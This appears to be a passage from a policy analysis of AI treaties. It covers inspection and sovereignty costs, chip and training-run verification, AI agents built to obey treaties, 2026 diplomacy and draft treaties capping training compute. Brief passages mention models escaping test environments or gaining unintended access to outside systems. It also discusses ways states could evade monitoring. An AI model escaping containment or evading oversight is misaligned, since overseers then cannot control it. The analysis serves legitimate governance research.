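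Deciding whether to admit rivals is harder. *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, a review article by the political scientist Allison Carnegie, discusses the tension leading states may face between keeping rivals out for security reasons and letting them in. With a cap on frontier AI, excluding the main rival would probably be more dangerous than admitting it.

### Reassuring founders and latecomers

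Founders feel safest when they can judge each applicant, demand changes before entry and prevent newcomers from weakening the rules. Because expulsion is so rare, they also have the most leverage before a state joins. Invitation and negotiated terms therefore suit them best. Latecomers instead want conditions written into the treaty, entry that no single member can block, and the same vote as existing members. Open accession gives them most of this.

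The conflict is sharpest over discretion, because a founder that is free to refuse an unreliable applicant can also demand unrelated favours or exclude a rival. Objective tests of an applicant's conduct can reduce this conflict. The FATF's evaluations give founders evidence that a newcomer will comply and give the newcomer a published standard to meet. But FATF members still decide whether a country is important enough to join, and most of the countries that follow the FATF's standards have no direct part in setting them.

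These problems are a good reason for the United States and China to found an AI treaty together. If the United States and its allies founded it first, China would have to ask them for admission and accept rules written without it. The United States would be just as reluctant to join a treaty that China had founded. Smaller states could join later under open accession, with inspection duties fixed in the treaty text. Their entry would alarm the two founders much less if the smaller states could not outvote them on the cap, though many of those states would resent having so little say.

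## How much inspection can rival AI powers accept?

The United States and China could agree on a cap on AI training, how to change it and who may join later, and still fail to conclude a treaty because neither would let the other verify compliance. Inspection is a sovereignty cost separate from the cap. A government that intends to comply gives up little by accepting the cap, but it must still admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, where they may learn how its companies train models and how its armed forces use them.

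### Why rivals refuse to be watched

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree not to arm, when doing so would often keep the same balance of power for less money. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can remove its rival's fear by letting the rival inspect it. In their model, if inspection had no drawback, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

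Inspections also reveal things that would help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race. Monitoring must therefore be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Some invented figures show how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 30 from an undetected violation and lose 10 from a detected one. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 75 per cent. Its rival's spies and satellites would detect 40 per cent of violations. Inspections can raise that figure, but every 10 percentage points also give the rival secrets worth 3, and the rival values the treaty at 12. The rival would keep the treaty if detection is no higher than 80 per cent, so any level from 75 to 80 per cent would work. If every 10 points revealed secrets worth 4, the ceiling would fall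 to 70 per cent, and no level of inspection would satisfy both states.

If an undetected violation were worth 90, the minimum chance of detection needed for the state to comply would rise to 90 per cent. Many governments fear that a secret lead in AI would be worth about that much relative to the penalty, which makes AI a hard case even before anyone considers what inspectors might see.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were very hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

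Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how rival powers can agree on limited inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The final arrangements were narrower. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments signed the treaty knowing that some violations might go undetected.

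The cases fit the theory well, but governments' statements are an imperfect measure of how dangerous inspection is. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their generals had opposed inspectors largely to hide waste and incompetence. A government may likewise cite national security when it is mainly protecting a company or a ministry from embarrassment.

### Technologies with civilian uses

The danger of inspection also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, comparing how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and they learn more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

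| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments tolerate this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology. Inspection was harder to accept for satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify, because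 spacecraft built for other purposes could do the same job. Inspecting them would have exposed too much about American military and civilian activity in space.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the dead zone, alongside satellites. It may be possible to tell whether a system's purpose is military only by examining its inner workings, and the same methods will be used in weapons, intelligence work and commerce. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to control military AI to fail even if both sides want restraint. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

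This is a strong argument against a ban on military AI, but a weaker one against a cap on training. A run above a certain size would be a violation whatever its purpose, as an unauthorised plant would have been under the American nuclear plan of 1946. Coe and Vaynman mention a more extreme version, in which the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles to make mechanised armies easier to monitor, but would have badly damaged their economies. A cap on the very largest training runs would burden civilians less, but would still restrict commercial models as well as military ones. It also wouldn't solve the other half of the problem, which is that inspectors checking the size of a run may learn a great deal about everything else in the building.

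### What an AI inspector would see

How much they learn depends on what they have to look at.

| Object of inspection | Who or what could observe it | What this could confirm | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Inspectors, cameras, or chips that report their own location | How much computing power a state has, and where | Total capacity and possible targets for attack |
| Data centres | Satellites, intelligence agencies, inspectors | That the state has declared all its sites | Layout, and any military equipment nearby |
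| Training runs | Devices on or near the chips, or a partial repeat of the run | That the run stayed below the cap | Code, training data and the finished model |
| Models in use | Testers and monitoring devices | That the model in use is the one that passed the tests | Customers' data, and military or intelligence work |
| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | That no hidden project exists | Unpublished methods and future plans |

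Counting chips is the closest AI equivalent to counting battleships. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, while developers may soon be able to train one model across many sites, each too small to stand out.

How intrusive inspections are depends partly on how many chips a site can have before it must be monitored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state could combine clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips, so even fairly small data centres might need monitoring. A lower threshold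 would leave less room to cheat, but it would take inspectors beyond a few industrial sites into many places that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Research is the hardest to observe. A better training method may exist only in a few people's notes, yet it can reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. Inspectors could question the researchers, but a government would be asking its most valuable experts to talk to a rival. A treaty would more realistically leave research alone and lower the cap on computing power as methods improved, which again raises the question of who decides on revisions.

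Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at sites owned by civilian firms with no security role. Many AI data centres meet that description, but fewer will as armed forces and intelligence agencies come to rely on them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. This is much cheaper to do before a facility is built than afterwards.

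### Checks that reveal little

Harack and colleagues propose automating inspection to try to reconcile it with secrecy. Equipment in a data centre would record a digital fingerprint of the code and data in use. The fingerprint reveals nothing by itself, but it can later be used to prove that the state has submitted the same material for testing. That testing would take place in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Software there would check the material against the treaty's rules, and only the result would be released. A Chinese official could then learn that an American training run was within the cap without seeing the model.

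Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, most of them independent of one another. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had an even chance of detecting a violation, it would escape all three one time in eight. But the layers have to cover every route, because a violator will choose the least protected one, and sensors can't help with a data centre that nobody knows about.

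The three studies differ in emphasis but give broadly similar estimates of readiness.

| Study | Usable now or soon | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Most other methods, which need years of research; one device to add to existing chips might take under two years to design and test |
| Baker and colleagues | Methods that rely on staff and intelligence | Devices on or near chips, which a state could probably evade without substantial progress |
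| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources, and some to share chips or knowledge | Rules on computing in data centres, which are unverifiable today but could become verifiable within about five years |

Harack and colleagues think some monitoring devices outside the chip could be ready after several months of focused effort, but new features inside chips would take several years to design and spread. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years. All these periods count from when governments begin a serious effort, not from when the studies came out. The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, who each worked on one of the other two, also co-wrote the Harack study.

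More seriously, the methods available soonest tend to reveal the most. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and technically they are probably right. But they assume substantial political will, and Coe and Vaynman found governments refusing exactly this kind of access. If a crisis made a treaty urgent next year, negotiators would have to rely on inspectors and interviews, with few of the devices meant to make inspection tolerable.

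Rival states would still need some trust if they used a neutral inspector or data centre. Coe and Vaynman note that states could use a third party as inspector, but each may fear that the inspector is biased or that its rival has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq. In a neutral data centre, both sides could examine the software but could not fully examine the most advanced chips, because the techniques that might do so would destroy the chips, according to Harack and colleagues. China and the United States would therefore each have to take chips designed in the other country partly on trust.

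### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

The article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into AI systems. Governments may soon use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for much of their military, economic and intelligence work. A treaty-following agent would obey its government's instructions except where they would breach a designated treaty. For example, it would refuse to attack another country's power grid if the treaty prohibited this.

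One attraction of AI agents that obey treaties is that rivals could monitor each other less. A state would not need to watch everything its rival did with AI if it knew that the rival's agents could not do what the treaty forbids. Agents could also follow rules outside AI treaties, such as export controls or the laws of war, in the same way. The article proposes that agents interpret treaties by the rules of the Vienna Convention, or that a treaty set its own rules and create a body to settle disputes.

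This argument depends heavily on a condition that would be hard to verify. A government could show its rival a compliant agent and then run a different one, so the rival would have to check which model was in use. That check is one of the hardest tasks in the verification studies, and it would require monitoring the military and intelligence systems that states most want to hide. The proposal could reduce how much inspectors need to see, but inspections would still be necessary.

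Another weakness is that AI systems may not reliably refuse to violate agreements. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of substantial work could probably make systems of the kind available in 2024 do so. For far more capable systems, they think this may be as hard as the general problem of making AI do what people intend. The article also focuses on agents that states deploy rather than private ones, and its proposal would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

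Treaty-following agents would also impose sovereignty costs. A state whose agents applied the text impartially could no longer interpret vague rules in its own favour. If a majority voted to lower a limit, someone would have to update every member's agents, including those of states that had voted against the change. States would also need a way to release their agents from the treaty when they lawfully withdrew, but they could use the same mechanism to cheat while still members.

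### Would limited checks be enough?

Chatham House, a London policy institute, judged in 2026 that enforceable agreements were then politically untenable for both leading powers. In its view, the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential models and training processes. Lasting governance may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination.

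China objects to a particular kind of inspection, so a neutral data centre that could confirm compliance without anyone seeing the model would answer much of its objection, though China might still refuse to submit its models to a facility it did not control. The American objection is about motive, so better technology would answer only part of it. Washington may still not want restraint, even though verification can assure it that restraint will not hand China the lead.

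Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and argues that limited checks are enough if violations are detectable and harm the violator enough to make compliance rational. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which development steps would then slow or stop. Coe and Vaynman's model supports the general point because no deal in it requires certain detection. The 1987 missile treaty is a real example of such a deal.

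Both governments might find it easiest to supervise their own companies and watch each other through intelligence, as the naval powers did in the 1920s. This would be the least intrusive option. Harack and colleagues think outside observation can reveal, in broad terms, a rival's investment in chips and power supplies, but not reliably what its computers are doing. This approach might therefore support a limit on the number of advanced chips or the size of data centres. It would work poorly for a cap on individual training runs, and even worse for Wagman's warning signs, most of which appear inside a laboratory.

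Limited checks would have to detect a violation while it was still under way, because a successful violator may be too far ahead to punish. A training run that occupies thousands of chips for months gives inspectors some time, as building a battleship once did. Improved algorithms will shorten that time, so inspections that were enough when the treaty was signed may not be five years later. Each government would then have to decide whether to admit more inspectors than it had agreed to.

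## What governments have accepted on AI so far

No treaty limiting frontier AI is in force, so no great power has yet complied with one, tried to change one or left one. But governments have signed a human rights convention, founded an organisation in Shanghai, started a US–China dialogue and issued several declarations. Some of these require so little that a government's refusal to sign is more informative than its signature.

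### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. The Council's members had negotiated the text with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

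Parties to the Council of Europe's convention on AI must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights and democratic institutions. They must also assess risks and give people a way to seek a remedy when AI systems have violated their rights. According to the *Explanatory Report* (2024), the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

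The exemptions and final clauses in the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) leave nearly every important decision to the individual state. A government worried about sovereignty costs would look at these provisions first.

| Subject | What the convention provides | Worry it answers |
|---|---|---|
| National security | A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions | Outsiders judging secret work |
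| National defence | Entirely outside the convention | Limits on military AI |
| Research | Systems not yet available for use are outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Limits on development |
| Private firms | Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and may change its declaration at any time | Loss of authority over domestic industry |
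| Amendment | Takes effect only when every party has accepted it | New duties without consent |
| Accession | States that did not help negotiate need an invitation, to which all parties must consent | Unwelcome members |
| Withdrawal | Any party may leave with about three months' notice | Being trapped |

The convention restrains almost nothing that a cap on training would restrain. If a company trains the most capable model in the world on its own computers, the training run normally falls outside the convention because it is research on a system that nobody yet uses. If an intelligence agency later adopts the model, the national security exemption may apply. If the company sells the model to the public, its home government decides what the company must do.

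The choice over private firms is the most unusual of these provisions. The United States had pressed during the negotiations to leave companies out. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, says the convention covers both public and private actors because states negotiated it within the Council of Europe (Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The compromise resembles what functionalists recommend, since a cautious government can begin with light measures and tighten them as it learns. But it can also loosen them without penalty, so its partners cannot rely on those measures.

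The amendment rule is much less flexible, and each new party adds another veto. The rule protects states from revisions they do not want but makes any revision unlikely, as does the amendment rule in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The accession rule also treats the two leading AI powers differently. The United States can join without anyone's permission because it helped negotiate the convention. China did not take part in the negotiations, so any party could block it from joining. This would make the convention an awkward starting point for an agreement between the two countries.

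The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. More than a dozen governments signed in the first year, but none ratified. The European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU ratify the convention and planned to carry it out through the AI Act, which the EU had already adopted, so ratification would require little new from the EU. Because the treaty has so many exemptions, high sovereignty costs are unlikely to explain its slow start. Governments may have seen little reason to hurry because the text changed so little.

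### Washington's objection

The United States signed the convention under President Biden. Within a year, the Trump administration told other governments that it rejected international control of AI altogether. In a 2025 submission on the military use of AI, the US government said that efforts to control the technology through the UN or other global bodies were counterproductive. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated the position in New Delhi in February 2026 (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

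Kratsios was most explicit at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (News, 2026) reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. "Superintelligence" was the administration's new word for AI in general. He argued that American representatives would legislate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. The New Sovereigntists, whom Hathaway answered in 2007, made a similar complaint.

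Kratsios also warned that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". The remark shows a fear of what a modest agreement might become.

The administration is open to some international cooperation, evidently including multilateral statements that discourage regulation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, the under-secretary of state for economic affairs, saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies against certain national security threats. In early September, G20 governments, including those of China and Russia, endorsed non-binding, American-backed principles that favour sector-specific rules and discourage new regulatory agencies. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, also treats AI largely as a source of productivity and growth.

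### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six days after Kratsios spoke, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a committee of the board oversees the whole process.

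The risks to be monitored include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to outside systems in unintended ways. Several of the companies had recently disclosed such incidents.

The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

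The government has since added some of the missing details. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported in December that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord has no sovereignty cost, because the United States promised nothing to another state. But it does show which safeguards the administration finds acceptable. They are fairly similar to those the leaders of twenty other countries had called for eight days earlier.

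### What the middle powers asked for

Those leaders and the president of the European Commission issued their statement on 21 September, as the annual UN meetings began. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) include the leaders of Norway, Finland, Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

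The signatories called on companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, including by independent evaluators with enough access to judge its risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also suggested that UN members explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

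The leaders' statement is not binding. The Jakarta Post reported that they had urged binding measures, which is true of the testing they wanted companies to accept. The word "explore" commits a government to very little, and the signatories did not specify what states would have to do once a threshold had been crossed.

Both the accord and the Call for Control include independent evaluation of frontier models, but they differ on who would have authority over it. Under the accord, American companies answer to their own boards and, in time, perhaps to American law. The Call for Control aims for common standards and an international institution. The administration signed the accord but refused the international arrangement, which suggests that it objected less to independent evaluation than to sharing authority over it.

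None of the twenty countries that signed has a company at the frontier of AI, so mandatory testing would fall mainly on American and Chinese firms. Like the Dominican Republic under nuclear inspection, the signatories give up little, and they gain some influence over those firms. The support of so many middle powers is therefore weak evidence that a country such as Norway would accept the same authority over an industry of its own.

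France, which has a leading AI company, Mistral, stayed out of the Call for Control at the launch but hosted a further agreement in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first governments to sign, alongside ten companies and several civil society groups. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing results that are not sensitive. But "competent national authorities" will establish or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance. A government with an industry to protect could accept common methods more easily because its own authorities kept the final decision.

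Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed in Paris too. Two of the companies in the White House Accord endorsed oversight by public authorities within six weeks of promising the president that they would police themselves. They may have found this easy because the declaration gives public authorities no new powers. Still, opposition in Washington to international cooperation does not come simply from the companies that would have to comply. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also asked for common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

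### China's organisation in Shanghai

China chose to found an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), it will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and work by extensive consultation.

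WAICO's founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control, so the two groups are not mutually exclusive.

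RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider cooperation, better access to AI technology and services, and safe and trustworthy AI among the organisation's aims. A state can pursue all of these without limiting what it develops. Membership offers something useful to a country with few chips and researchers, which gives up very little of its freedom to make its own decisions by joining.

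China's sovereignty cost is probably lower still, because it proposed the organisation, hosts it and is by far the strongest AI power among the founders. Even if every member had an equal vote, China would have considerable influence over the staff and the agenda as the host with the most money and technology to offer. Stone found this kind of informal control in the IMF, although WAICO's stated aims include nothing comparable to IMF loans that it could withhold.

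At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, appealed to the same countries. He accused certain major powers of using monopoly to keep their technological lead and insisted that AI should not become a game for rich countries, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

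It is hard to know how much of this China would accept if it became binding. While the United States blocks global rules, China can support them in general terms with little risk of being asked to open its data centres. There is some reason to doubt that it would accept binding rules, because it has not joined the Call for Control, which mentioned verification, or any agreement that would limit its own frontier models.

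### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than their speeches at the UN suggest. Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September, officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

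Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump announced that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke compared the two versions in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The most specific result of the US-China talks was an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement to reporters, but no written statement after the talks included it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

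| Subject | Who announced it | What is known of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | The United States, after the September summit | Governments will talk and may notify each other; no limit on AI |
| "Joint guardrails" | President Trump, in November | No details |
| AI under human control | China's account of the November talks | A general aim |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Treasury Secretary Bessent, in November | Not in any written statement |

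Without a text, "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that an officer switched the system on. Each government can interpret the promise as it likes, and neither can show that the other has broken it. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment whose scope both governments understood.

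An incident channel could still be worth having. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement did not limit either side's arsenal, but eight months later they signed the ABM Treaty. The two rivals were able to start with notification and go on to real limits, though the sequence does not show that the first agreement led to the second.

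Notification about AI would be harder because an accidental explosion is difficult to hide, but only the laboratory may know when a model escapes its test environment. A government that reported such an escape would also reveal something about its most advanced systems to its rival. Each side will decide for itself which incidents are serious enough to report, and will be tempted to report only those the other could discover anyway.

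### Rivalry, uncertainty or control without rules

Trump has been more open than most leaders about fearing a rival's gains. IANS reported that at the signing of the accord, he predicted that AI would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. A week earlier, he had told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and would remain so.

A leader with that belief has a sound realist reason to refuse a cap. Suppose the United States could train a system at level 100 and China one at level 60. A cap at 100 would stop the American advance at once but let China keep improving until it caught up. If the added safety were worth 10 to each country and the lost lead moved 4 units from the United States to China, the United States would gain 6 from the treaty and China 14. By Grieco's formula, the United States would refuse once k passed 0.75, a low value for two rivals.

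Fear of China explains why Washington opposes limits on AI, but not why it opposes bodies that impose none. The Call for Control would not have narrowed the American lead, and China had not signed it. Fear of China also doesn't explain the change since 2024, because the rivalry was already intense when Biden signed the Council of Europe convention. A new president took office within a few months, and, as with the health regulations, an election seems to have been decisive.

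The evidence that the Trump administration is being cautious because it is uncertain lies mostly in what its officials say. Kratsios told the Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," which is almost a summary of the functionalist position. But functionalists expect an uncertain government to seek a short trial, a review or an easy exit, and the administration has proposed none of these and objects to the forum itself. Kratsios had also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation" in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A government so sure that the worst dangers are exaggerated rejects even a small sovereignty cost because it expects little benefit from an agreement, not because it is waiting for better information.

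Uncertainty explains the Council of Europe convention better. Governments that could not foresee how AI would develop gave themselves vetoes, exemptions and a quick exit, as the Rational Design project's conjectures predict. Realists can point out that the widest exemptions cover security and defence. Both explanations fit, and the convention requires too little of governments to test one against the other.

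The third reading, that leading states want control without rules that bind themselves, fits American policy best. The same CSIS analysis describes a 2025 executive order that promotes the worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models to secure American dominance. Kratsios spoke of helping partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American chips and models depends on decisions made in Washington and California, although it has signed no treaty and has no vote. The United States would keep residual control because its companies own the technology. The accord works similarly at home, where the president can summon the companies and press them, but no law obliges either side to do anything in particular.

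China's conduct fits this interpretation less well. It has founded an organisation with formal members and publicly supports the UN. But it too has accepted no limit on its own frontier systems, and it offers other countries access to its technology through a body based in Shanghai.

This preference is largely compatible with the realist explanation, since a state that fears falling behind has good reason to want influence without obligations. But the two imply different treatment of third countries. If fear of China were the whole explanation, the United States should be willing to accept common rules with its allies, whose gains threaten it far less. Instead, it has told them to regulate for themselves and buy American.

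Control of this kind works only on countries that depend on the leader's technology. China has its own models and a growing supply of its own chips, so Washington cannot control Chinese laboratories by deciding what to sell them. That may be why the administration rejected an institution open to everyone and, a day later, discussed AI incidents with China, the one government it could not control by other means.

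## Revision, entry and exit in draft treaties on frontier AI

A US–China agreement that covered more than incident reporting would have to settle who could change its limits, who could join and how a state could leave. Governments have not negotiated such a text, but researchers have drafted several.

The two most detailed drafts date from 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, an American research group, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its governance team wrote the other draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and published it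 that November. The two drafts have nearly the same fifteen articles but put different governments in charge.

Both drafts ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single calculations by a computer) and put runs above 10²² under international supervision. The 10²⁴ limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The drafts also restrict research into better training methods. The numbers are offered as guesses that governments are expected to change, so a government would care at least as much about who controls revision as about the starting limit.

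### Who governs

| Subject | Book draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of all parties | Meets yearly with one vote each, elects council members and adopts the budget | None, apart from review conferences |
| Executive council | 15 seats: the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others later |
| Changes to limits and definitions | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
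| Amendments | Every party must accept, or none may object within 90 days if the council recommends the change | Consensus of the council, binding every party |
| Challenge inspections | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Data on declared training runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the United States and China |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

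In the book draft, the limit on training counts as a technical matter, so the council can change it by majority vote. The ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones, and the United States would have one vote in fifteen on a limit that mainly restricted American companies. But any state could block an amendment alone by objecting under the 90-day procedure. The procedure for changing the chemical weapons lists is similar, except that an objection there only leads to a vote.

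The book draft also sets no minimum for the limit. Governments accepted binding votes under the Montreal Protocol partly because they could foresee the worst outcome. A majority of this council could lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁰, and no government could estimate today what that would cost in ten years.

Scher and colleagues give control to the United States and China, the two countries they think any agreement needs. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them, and any it does adopt bind all parties without ratification. The regime is therefore flexible for the United States and China, which each keep a veto, but close to hierarchical control for everyone else.

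The two drafts differ most clearly on inspections. Under the book draft, a majority of the council could demand access to a suspected site in the United States within 24 hours. Under the later draft, the United States would have to agree to any inspection of itself, while Brazil or India would have no such protection. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with permanent monitoring of declared data centres and by letting the United States and China run their own verification. The technical body must report everything it learns to both countries. A French company's training data would remain at its own site, but the United States and China would receive whatever the inspectors reported about it.

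### What members gain and outsiders lose

Neither draft has an accession article, so under the Vienna Convention's defaults a single party might be able to keep an applicant out. Scher and colleagues want as many members as possible, but a real treaty should state the terms for joining. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

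The main benefit of joining is access to chips. Only parties may own or operate large clusters. They can normally buy AI chips from one another, while the drafts presume that sales to outsiders will be refused. Even ordinary advanced chips can go to outsiders only with permission. States therefore lose something by staying out, which is not true of most caps. The book draft also gives an entrant a vote in the assembly and a chance of a council seat. The later draft gives it neither, although the council may invite it to join some discussions.

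Members would still face close control of their industries. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council must agree by consensus to any sale of chip-making equipment from one party to another. For example, a Dutch company could not sell a lithography machine to a factory in Japan without approval from both the United States and China. The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips.

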